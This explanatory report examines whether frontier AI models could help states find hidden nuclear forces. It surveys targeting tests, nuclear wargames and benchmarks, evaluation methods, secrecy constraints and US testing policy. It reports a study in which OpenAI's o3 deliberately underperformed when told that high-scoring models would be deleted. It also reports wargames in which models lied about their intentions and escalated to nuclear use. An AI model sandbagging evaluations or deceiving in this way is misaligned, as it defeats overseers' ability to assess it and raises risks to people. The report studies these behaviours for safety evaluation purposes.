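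Another test measured whether models could navigate a small simulated drone when satellite positioning fails. Four of the five models could fly the route with an accurate signal. When the signal disappeared, Opus 5 reached the destination on about a third of flights, and every model did poorly when the simulation supplied subtly false positions. The models did worse with false data than with no data, which is consistent with Edward Geist's argument that AI has particular trouble with an opponent who plants false information, although a small drone in a simulation is a very limited test of that idea.

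Anthropic regards the drone results as a lower bound because the models worked without the internet or a human engineer, and a real weapons team would have both. But a real team would also have to build hardware and make it work outdoors, which the simulation left out.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measured uplift, as Anthropic acknowledges. GeoGuessr players' scores provide a human baseline, but they don't show how well an intelligence agency would do without the model.

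Anthropic also used no military sensor data, such as radar images, sonar recordings or intercepted signals. The models saw posts and pictures of the kind people share online. In most cases the people concerned had published the material themselves, whereas an army tries to leave as little trace of its launchers as it can.

The targeting tests had no meaningful time pressure either. A model's answer can count as correct even if the photograph is years old, but a launcher's position is useful only until the crew moves it. Anthropic says its tests mostly represent searching for people in large cities, and it leaves finding something in near-real time in less populated areas to future research.

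The table below sets the three abilities at issue against the nearest test of a frontier model.

| Ability | Nearest published test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Linking accounts in 200 invented cases | All the evidence is text, and most of the difficulty of combining different sensors is missing |
| Locating mobile launchers | Locating 6,000 photographs | The pictures are old, and nobody took them in order to find a hidden vehicle |
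| Ocean surveillance | None | No frontier model has a published score on sonar or other ocean data |

The resemblance in the first row is loose. Deciding whether two accounts belong to one person is somewhat like deciding whether two reports describe one truck, and a model that did very badly at the first might struggle with the second. But we could infer little from a high score about how the same model would handle a radar image that conflicted with an intercepted radio message. Engineers have tested specialised programs on sonar recordings and military images for decades, but those results don't show what a general-purpose model can do.

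The end of Anthropic's post is relevant to this gap. Anthropic argues that better software for sensing and responding to the surroundings would be valuable in space and undersea warfare as well as in drones, and that models that became more innovative researchers in this area could cause "geopolitical disruption". It adds that "developing tests to provide early warning will be a crucial area of work". The passage does not mention nuclear forces or give a date, but it is the clearest public sign that a leading developer sees undersea warfare as something to test for. It concerns models that invent better methods more than models that study existing recordings.

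The models tested in September are no longer the newest. By December 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had followed Kimi K3. Anthropic saw no sign in September that progress was about to level off, so its scores from those tests probably understate what the best models can now do.

People have already tried to use AI for surveillance and weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. State-aligned groups in China and Iran used its models to profile dissidents, and a consultant for Mali's intelligence service used them to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Of six cases involving conventional weapons, three came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen, where a group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.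 One Chinese case concerned undersea warfare, but the user was working on torpedo defence, not submarine detection. In a separate case, a user linked to Iran compiled targeting material on US naval forces from public sources. None of these cases involved the Mythos models or a search for nuclear forces. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and banning the Malian account did not stop the surveillance system, which ran on local computers with its own models.

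### Tests of nuclear judgement

The best-known tests of AI models on nuclear matters measure what a model advises, not how well it can find weapons. A model that advises restraint in every crisis could still be very good at locating mobile missile launchers.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

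The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, a much larger attack on the other's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding to the opponent. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides feared a first strike, the situation that strategic stability is supposed to prevent. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

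GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safely restrained in one test can be dangerously aggressive in another. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) called the results "sobering" and noted that the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as one more step in escalation.

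The rules of the game may explain much of this. The side that took the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. A concession therefore usually brought a model closer to losing, and the models had no real population to lose in a war. Payne argues that the rules can't fully explain the results, because the three models behaved very differently under the same conditions. That is a fair point about the differences between the models, but it doesn't show that any of them would escalate as readily in a game that rewarded peace.

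League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a small experiment that points to the same conclusion. Their models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and set their own aims. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson say they can't tell which change mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their design differed from Payne's in at least two ways.

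Another possible explanation is the models' training data. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private. A model trained on public texts would therefore learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie add that games between AI models provide evidence about AI models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

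Payne acknowledges some of these limits, noting that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models have since replaced all three that took part.

A much larger test appeared in August 2026. Scale AI's December summary, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), says the company built the benchmark with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight frontier models gave about 380,000 answers. The August paper, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), divides the scenarios into 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and on acquiring them.

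In the escalation scenarios, some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23 per cent of the time and others 8 per cent. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant for only three of the eight models.

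These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's much higher figure of 95 per cent, because Scale AI counted single answers, including nuclear threats as well as nuclear use, while Payne counted whole games. An average game contained about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 8 per cent chance of being nuclear, more than 90 per cent of such games would include at least one nuclear choice. This calculation is only an illustration, since real choices in a crisis depend on each other, but it shows that a fairly low rate per decision can produce a high rate per game.

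The answers were also inconsistent. Scale AI and CSIS put the same escalation questions to each model five times, and on average a model gave five identical answers for only 43 per cent of prompts. Individual models ranged from 25 to 72 per cent. Scale AI and CSIS recommend repeating every question and shuffling the order of the options. They also recommend reporting each subject separately, because models that behaved alike on escalation often differed on arms control.

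Scale AI warns against treating the results as a ranking. Nuclear policy questions have no established correct answers, and the benchmark can't show whether a difference in answers reflects bias in a model or a real difference between situations. For example, North Korea has weaker conventional forces than the United States, so an adviser might have reasons to advise North Korea, but not the United States, to make nuclear threats. A test of finding hidden launchers could be scored against the launchers' actual locations, if its designers knew them.

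*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, objects that studies like Payne's test a role that no government is likely to give to AI. It argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, don't hand over their most important decisions, and that arms races, miscalculation and shorter warning times are more realistic dangers. Scale AI and CSIS agree that AI should not make nuclear decisions but think it may still shape the analysis that reaches the people who do. That is a good reason to study models' advice, even if the commentary is right that leaders will keep these decisions for themselves.

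Neither project tested whether the weapons could survive an attack. Payne told the models in their briefing that one side's forces had high survivability and the other's moderate, and the models reasoned from those ratings. In reality, better detection might change the ratings, and a leader who saw them falling could have a reason to escalate that is unrelated to any model's temperament.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that armed forces want AI for dynamic conventional warfare, where it can help them find hidden targets as conditions change. In the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones could find and destroy them. Those missiles were conventional, but the hunt for them was far more like a search for nuclear launchers than a crisis game is. The commentary gives no figure for how many more missiles the drones found because of AI.

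## What a test would measure, and what a score could show

A test score is evidence of a skill. Evidence of AI's effect in a war would be, for example, a count of the extra missiles that American drones found because of AI. The gap between skill and effect is unusually large for hidden nuclear forces, because a state could disarm a rival only if many skills worked at the same time, and almost every time.

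### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno (CSIS, August 2026), explains this distance with a metaphor of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever that actor can use to reach the gate, such as money, expertise, equipment and materials, and AI can add rungs to it. A high gate is hard to reach, regardless of how severe the harm is.

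On this account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a constraint on the actor. It becomes significantly dangerous when it brings more actors within reach of causing the harm, or lets them cause it much faster, more reliably, more secretly or on a larger scale. A model might explain uranium enrichment perfectly and leave an amateur no nearer to a bomb, because the amateur still has no centrifuges.

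Musheno does not apply this framework to a disarming strike, but it fits fairly well. A nuclear-armed state already has more of the necessary capabilities than anyone else, but it must clear a higher threshold than almost any other. A model that is excellent at interpreting satellite images might supply the missing capability for a state with many satellites, accurate missiles and too few analysts. The same model, with the same score, would add very little for a state with few satellites.

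The threshold also depends on whose weapons the state is looking for. Britain may have a single missile submarine at sea, while Russia has missiles on submarines, on trucks and in silos. A developer's claim that a model can or can't undermine deterrence therefore makes sense only if it names both the state doing the searching and the state whose weapons are being sought.

A fixed capability threshold suits nuclear deterrence less well than biological attack, because the targeted state can strengthen its defences as AI models improve. Defenders against biological attack can also adapt, with vaccines or by screening DNA orders, but they rarely know who will attack them. A nuclear-armed state knows its rivals and may plan against them for decades.

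CSIS recommends that testers report not only a score but also the harm and the actor, what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model weakens, how much faster or more reliable the actor becomes, what physical and human limits remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders. An AI company could measure some of the change in speed and reliability by experiment, but for hidden nuclear forces, most of the other items depend on military knowledge that a company doesn't have.

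### Four kinds of measurement

The quickest tests ask a model questions with known answers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers need only days to compare a new model this way with one they have already judged safe. There is no such public reference point for finding nuclear forces. Questions about sonar or radar could still show that a weak model lacks the background knowledge to help a specialist.

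Much of the specialist literature is public, so a model could score well on a test by remembering it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general ability. If a newer model scores better on questions about submarines, that might mean only that it is more capable in general.

A second method uses a safe stand-in for the real task, built from open civilian data, much as Anthropic used Flickr photographs to study the search for people. A stand-in could show whether a model can do the kind of reasoning involved and how quickly models are improving at it. It is much harder to establish whether success would carry over to the real task.

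Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions, calculate how similar the tasks are, and check that results on the stand-in predict results on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about less similar ones. They suggest, as an example of a passing standard, an R² above 0.25, which means that the stand-in accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. Up to three-quarters could remain unexplained, which may be good enough for an early warning but is far from the near certainty that an attacker would want. Researchers also cannot check predictions about a disarming strike against real results, because no military can rehearse one on a rival's actual forces.

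Testers can also choose the wrong stand-in. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may fail at the bottleneck the experts picked and still help in a way nobody tested. Two models with complementary strengths might do together what neither can alone.

Comparing people with and without a model comes closer to measuring uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether the people using it add anything or only pass on its answers. A military would also want to know this, because it would affect whether analysts could safely leave some of the work to the model.

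Two biology results show why the choice of task matters. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, just over half of the group with the model would have.) But when 153 people attempted a multistage procedure in a real laboratory, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed it. Writing a protocol is only one step, and the laboratory work still has to follow. Similarly, a model could help people interpret a clean recording of a submarine without helping a navy follow one across an ocean.

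In a trial on finding nuclear forces, the participants would have to resemble a state's own analysts. There are few such people, and their employers may not want to lend them to an AI company. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues want enough participants to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Because such trials can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using completed ones to work out how ordinary benchmark scores relate to uplift, and then estimating each new model's uplift from its scores. This method needs some completed trials to start from, and nobody has published one on finding nuclear forces.

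Tests of research ability concern the indirect route, and matter most if Pimpale is right about what a large lead in AI could do. The Frontier Model Forum describes tests that compare how well a model and human experts solve research engineering problems. Some developers are also exploring partial credit on very hard tasks, to see progress before any model completes one. Partial credit would suit an ability that no current model is known to have, but it would not show whether finders or hiders would benefit first.

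### Ten submarines

Even an excellent result on a realistic test would fall well short of showing that a state could disarm its rival. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and a state using a new model has a 0.9 probability of finding each one. These numbers are invented, and far more favourable to the searcher than anything in the public evidence on submarines in the open ocean. On average, the state would still miss one submarine, and if the searches are independent, its chance of finding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35.

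| Chance of finding each submarine | Average number that escape | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At a score of 0.9, the state would probably miss at least one submarine, although 0.9 would be an outstanding score on most tests. At 0.99, the chance of missing at least one is still about one in ten.

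The same table shows a problem with the usual way of reporting uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it, and give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might look for. A model that raised the chance of finding each submarine from 0.1 to 0.5 would meet that standard, although five of the ten submarines would still escape on average. A model that raised that chance from 0.9 to 0.99 would score a ratio of only 1.1, but it would raise the chance of finding all ten from about one in three to nine in ten.

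Comparing success rates as a ratio makes sense for amateurs attempting a single task, but here it could lead evaluators to worry about the wrong model. Counting misses instead would help, because both sides care about how many submarines escape. On average, that number falls tenfold when the chance of finding each submarine rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

A system's miss rate is hard to measure once misses become rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses fewer than one submarine in a hundred, testers would need about 300 attempts in a row without a miss. A company might manage that on a computer with recorded data. A navy has far fewer than 300 opportunities to practise on a rival's missile submarines in nuclear-crisis conditions, so its leaders would have to trust the last few percentage points of reliability without testing them.

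The table also assumes that missing one submarine makes it no more or less likely that the state will miss another, which is often false. If the rival fits all ten boats with the same countermeasure, the state might find all ten in 90% of attempts and none in the other 10%. The score is still 0.9, but the chance of finding all ten has risen from 0.35 to 0.9, and a failure now leaves ten submarines instead of one or two. If instead one boat always patrols where the sensors don't reach, the state might find exactly nine every time. The score is again 0.9, but the chance of finding all ten is zero.

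The state would also have to destroy the submarines it finds. If it finds each submarine with probability 0.99 and destroys each one it finds with probability 0.95, its chance of eliminating all ten falls from 0.90 to about 0.54. It would still have to deal with any trucks, silos and bombers.

The rival can also respond, for example with quieter machinery or better decoys. If that cut the chance of finding each boat from 0.99 to 0.95, the chance of finding all ten would drop to 0.60, but the model's score on last year's recordings would not change.

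### What a low score could show

Interpreting a low score also depends on assumptions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe: that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that testers will see early signs before a dangerous capability arrives.

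The first premise is weaker when the user is a state. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as a realistic adversary would. For an amateur, that may mean clever prompts and common tricks for getting round refusals. A military could retrain the model on its own secret data, connect it to specialised software and spend years improving the combination. A poor score from the ordinary version of a model is weak evidence of what such a military could get it to do. The Forum also suggests treating results as valid for only a limited time, because users keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

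The second premise is more plausible for new hardware, which passes through laboratories and sea trials, than for better analysis of data a state already holds. Someone might discover a much better way to use an existing model, and developers would then have no new model to test.

A trial that finds no significant difference between people with and without a model may have had too few participants to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims safety from such a result should show statistically that any effect lies within limits set in advance. Models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *Evaluation Awareness*, by O'Brien, reports that OpenAI's o3 did this when a hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted.

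A low score is most informative when the test is easier than the real task. If a model had clear recordings, no decoys and plenty of time, and specialists had trained it seriously for the purpose, a poor result would be good evidence that it could not help a navy much at sea. A high score on the same test would be much weaker evidence that it could. Early tests on open data would therefore be more useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities than for proving them.

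### How much success would matter

To set a capability threshold, a developer would have to decide how much success is dangerous. Strategists disagree on that because they disagree about what nuclear weapons are for.

A model might raise the chance of finding each of the ten submarines from 0.5 to 0.9. The mutual-destruction school would see little change, because the state still couldn't expect to escape retaliation. Supporters of damage limitation would see a very large change, because the expected number of submarines that escape would fall from five to one, perhaps sparing dozens of cities. They would therefore set the threshold much lower than the mutual-destruction school, which would put it close to certainty.

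Preble and Ruiz (2026) defend the first view in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*. They argue that a state needs a force that can survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, and that anything more signals offensive intent and provokes countermeasures. They re-examine four crises that supporters of nuclear superiority often cite, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and conclude that the leaders responsible found superiority irrelevant at best. Their most explicit opponent is the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who argued in a 2018 book that superiority does matter.

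But Preble and Ruiz limit their discussion of deterrence to attacks on a state's own territory. Much of the argument for damage limitation is about allies. Acton explains in *Optimal Deterrence* that its supporters hope a US promise to risk nuclear war for another country would be more believable if the United States could reduce its own losses. Evidence that superiority adds nothing to the defence of the homeland does not settle whether it makes that promise more believable.

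Acton rejects damage limitation for a more practical reason. He doubts that the United States could reduce the devastation enough for a president to regard nuclear war as significantly more desirable. Russia and China can hide their mobile launchers, launch their silo missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, and build more weapons. Only hiding the launchers would affect a test of a model's ability to locate targets. A model could find every missile truck in such a test, and a real attack could still fail to destroy the silo missiles because they had already been launched.

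Some supporters of damage limitation accept much of this. A study group that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory convened in 2023 conceded that such strikes would probably not limit death and destruction in the United States to a level its leaders would find acceptable, but it still saw moral value in saving some lives. Acton replies that the policy also makes nuclear war more likely, so it may increase deaths overall. For example, if it halved the deaths in a nuclear war but tripled the chance of having one, the expected number of deaths would rise by half. Nobody can measure either effect, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

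Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that what counts as meaningful damage limitation is a political question, not a technological one, because how much damage is unacceptable depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology. AI companies have no special ability to answer that question.

The lower threshold is still more useful for early warning, even if Acton is right about strategy. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), at the Livermore laboratory, notes that the United States still has the forces to carry out damage limitation, so even a partial improvement in finding Russian or Chinese weapons would interest Washington and worry Moscow and Beijing. Acton warns that such fear could lead them to take risky precautions and even to use nuclear weapons in a limited way to end a war quickly. A test that raised the alarm only when a disarming strike was nearly certain to succeed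 would warn of this too late.

### Measuring the balance between finding and hiding

Stability depends on how good one side is at finding things compared with how good the other is at hiding them. All the measures so far cover only the finding, but one published model is meant to describe the gap directly.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) studies a related contest between states that secretly try to build their first nuclear weapon and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that try to catch them. Its Relative Advantage Index is the hiders' ability minus the detectors'. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20, so the index starts at −30, with the detectors well ahead. When the two abilities are equal, a secret programme has a roughly even chance of being discovered.

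The ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme improves smoothly towards a limit, because companies keep making AI better at science and engineering whether or not anyone wants a bomb, while detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained broader powers after it emerged in 1991 that they had missed most of Iraq's secret programme.

The table below shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt over ten years. The last column assumes three large improvements in detection starting in the first year, instead of two modest ones starting in the third year.

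| Time for hiding ability to double at first | Modest detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

Most of the difference comes from when the hiders overtake detection. According to the equations, with modest upgrades this happens after a little more than six years in the slowest case and about one year in the fastest. Better detection almost removes the risk if AI improves slowly, but hardly reduces it if AI improves very fast. When AI improves quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. If more states try hiding once it looks safe, the risk in the fastest case rises from 33 to 76 per cent.

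For submarines and missile trucks, the roles would be reversed. The searching side could improve steadily as its software got better, while the hiding side would improve in jumps, when a navy bought quieter boats or an army changed how its crews operated. The Soviet Navy's response to American tracking was one such jump, and it came years late. If the comparison holds, defenders would do better to adopt modest countermeasures early than to wait for perfect ones.

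Measuring the gap would also correct a weakness of ordinary scores. A new frontier model might make a state better at searching and its rival better at designing decoys. A test of searching alone would show a worrying rise even if the balance between them had not changed. A small improvement in searching, on the other hand, could matter a great deal if the rival had made no progress in ten years. A developer could at least test whether its model is as useful for concealment as for detection, which is close to the last item on Musheno's list. The result would describe the real balance only if both states had equally good models and used them equally well.

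Allison and Herzog present their index as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. Nobody measured the starting values of 50 and 20, and the units have no physical meaning. A level score would also mean something different for an arsenal than for a secret bomb programme. A secret programme is one thing to find, so even odds of discovery seriously threaten it. With even odds of finding each of ten submarines, the chance of finding them all is about one in a thousand. The searching side would have to be far ahead before a disarming strike became plausible. Measuring its lead would require knowing how well the rival's countermeasures work, which the rival has every reason to hide as carefully as the weapons.

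## What secrecy prevents

States keep secret how well they can find hidden weapons. If a rival learned which of its submarines a state could hear, and from how far away, it could move their patrols or make them quieter. Militaries are therefore especially unwilling to share the most realistic test data.

### How classification works

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, classifies most American government secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to whether their release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To see a secret, a person needs a clearance at that level and a "need to know", meaning a job that requires the information. Intelligence agencies put extra controls on anything that could reveal a source or a method, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance may not be allowed to hear a particular sonar recording.

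Information about nuclear weapons falls under a stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the 1946 Act and kept it when it rewrote the law in 1954. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the nuclear material inside them. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning the law treats it as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone, whereas other information becomes secret only if the government owns or controls it and an official classifies it. It is unclear how far the government could enforce this. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

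Data for finding submarines and missile trucks would mostly fall under the ordinary classification system, because they concern sensors and intelligence rather than how warheads work. Navies and intelligence agencies control these data, while the Department of Energy controls most information about weapon design. A company could also, in principle, build a test from civilian data without creating a government secret.

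Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if the items together reveal something secret that none reveals alone. Sensor fusion combines data in this way, so a company under government contract could give a model only unclassified data and get back an answer that the government then classifies.

### People, data, computers and results

Most AI company staff and outside evaluators have no security clearance, and they can't apply for one on their own. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them, and with rare exceptions only US citizens qualify, while AI companies recruit from all over the world. If a model fails a secret task, the engineers best able to tell whether it lacked the skill or just got a badly worded prompt may not be allowed to read the prompt. A low score is already hard to interpret when a military could retrain the model, and this restriction would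 make it harder.

The test set itself can reveal secrets. If the answer key marks one truck in a picture as a real launcher and the next as a decoy, anyone who sees the key learns that the state can tell them apart. Officials could remove the revealing items before sharing the rest, but the remaining items would probably be cases that rivals already know the state can solve. A declassified test would therefore tend to be too easy, though a model's failure on it could still help rule a capability out.

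A model that reads secret data must also run on computers approved for secret data, which are normally cut off from the public internet. The developer has to put a copy of the model's weights there and trust someone else to guard them. This takes time. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic had spent more than a year working with a government nuclear agency on how to deploy its Claude models safely in top secret environments. Developers now release new models every few months, so by the time a secure test is finished, the public could easily have stopped using the model tested. If testers trained a copy further on secret data, they would presumably have to keep that copy there permanently, because it might reveal what it had learned.

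Finally, results drawn from classified material are usually classified too. A country that learned of a high score against one of its types of launcher would know that the concealment had failed, and it could use a low score to decide which concealment to keep. The government might therefore give the developer only a verdict, or nothing. A developer that doesn't know its model's score can't decide how well to protect the weights.

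The US government has prepared for part of this. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements "support testing in classified environments" and that evaluators from across government may take part. Cleared specialists could therefore test a model on data that its developers never see. Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't prevent testers from measuring a model's abilities.

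NIST named no test related to hidden nuclear forces, and the announcement is not evidence that anyone has run one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

### The nuclear safeguards precedent

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons, is the best public example of secret testing that led to something a company could use. The two became partners in April 2024 to assess whether models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information is so sensitive that a private company can't easily evaluate the risk alone.

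For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, choosing a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into its nuclear classifier.

Checking the classifier was harder, because the NNSA couldn't release its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. They instead used invented conversations, which Anthropic generated from examples that the NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. The two sides then repeated the process.

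| Part of the work | Who did it | What Anthropic's announcement disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Claude for nuclear risk | NNSA staff, in a secure environment | That it lasted a year, but no findings |
| Writing the warning signs | NNSA | That the list exists, but not its contents |
| Writing test conversations | Anthropic, from NNSA examples | That there were hundreds |
| Scoring the classifier | Anthropic, with NNSA checking the labels | Rates of detection, false alarms and overall accuracy |

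The most important findings are missing. Readers learned how well a filter works, but not whether Claude had given the NNSA's testers any dangerous information.

Even so, the few published numbers allow a modest outside check. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. These figures are consistent only if about three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, which suggests roughly 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms in 80 conversations, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 4 per cent, which would produce many false alarms in real use, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

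After deploying the classifier, Anthropic found that it had wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations as a group, then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

Part of this arrangement would also work for hidden nuclear forces. Government specialists could test a model in private and give the company a product with the secret details removed. The NNSA could describe worrying conversations without revealing how a warhead works, but it is harder to see what a navy could safely share, since a useful account of what a model did well would also reveal what the navy can hear. The NNSA also had no use for a chatbot that helps amateurs build bombs, whereas a navy might well want a model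 that finds submarines.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly directed CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials were said to be increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June by Amrith Ramkumar, based on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

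The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no such halt. It directs agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can find nuclear forces.

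CAISI still published some reports. On 17 July it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. Six days later, it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's publications list, on the website of its parent institute, NIST, also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance on measuring uplift.

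An Associated Press story in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), nevertheless said the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad for the months since June, but it may be true of the autumn, because the list has no entry on a model newer than GLM-5.3. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

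Every model with its own entry on the list since June is Chinese. American models appear only as comparisons; the GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The records show only that the centre has published no report devoted to an American model since the reported order, which is a narrower claim than the headlines made. Even before the order, the centre published few of its evaluations. By May it had completed more than 40, some on unreleased models, but its list shows only a handful of model reports.

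The rules for the new tests are secret too. An official told Semafor that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline. Leading companies had still not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for records. Keeping test questions secret protects the test, but without the rules, outsiders can't know what the government would consider dangerous.

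### For and against publishing

In a letter of 26 June, US senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help businesses avoid unsafe ones. He also supported the testing role of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

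These reasons apply only partly here. Businesses don't need to know whether a model can find missile trucks before they buy it. Legislators, arms control researchers and, above all, the governments that own the trucks would use that result. Publication would warn them and let others catch flawed tests, which matters because a frightened government may react to a capability that doesn't exist. For example, the accuracy claims of the US Air Force program that overstated its own performance would have made an alarming but false headline.

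A government could learn from published test results that a model is worth trying for a purpose it had not considered. A detailed account of where the model failed would show engineers what to fix. A high score might frighten a rival into risky precautions, whether or not it is good evidence of what would happen in a real war.

The tasks, data and analysis of failures in a report would do most to guide misuse, while the headline conclusion would do most to alarm a rival. Withholding the tasks, the usual compromise for biology and cyberattack, therefore helps to prevent misuse but does little to avoid alarming a rival.

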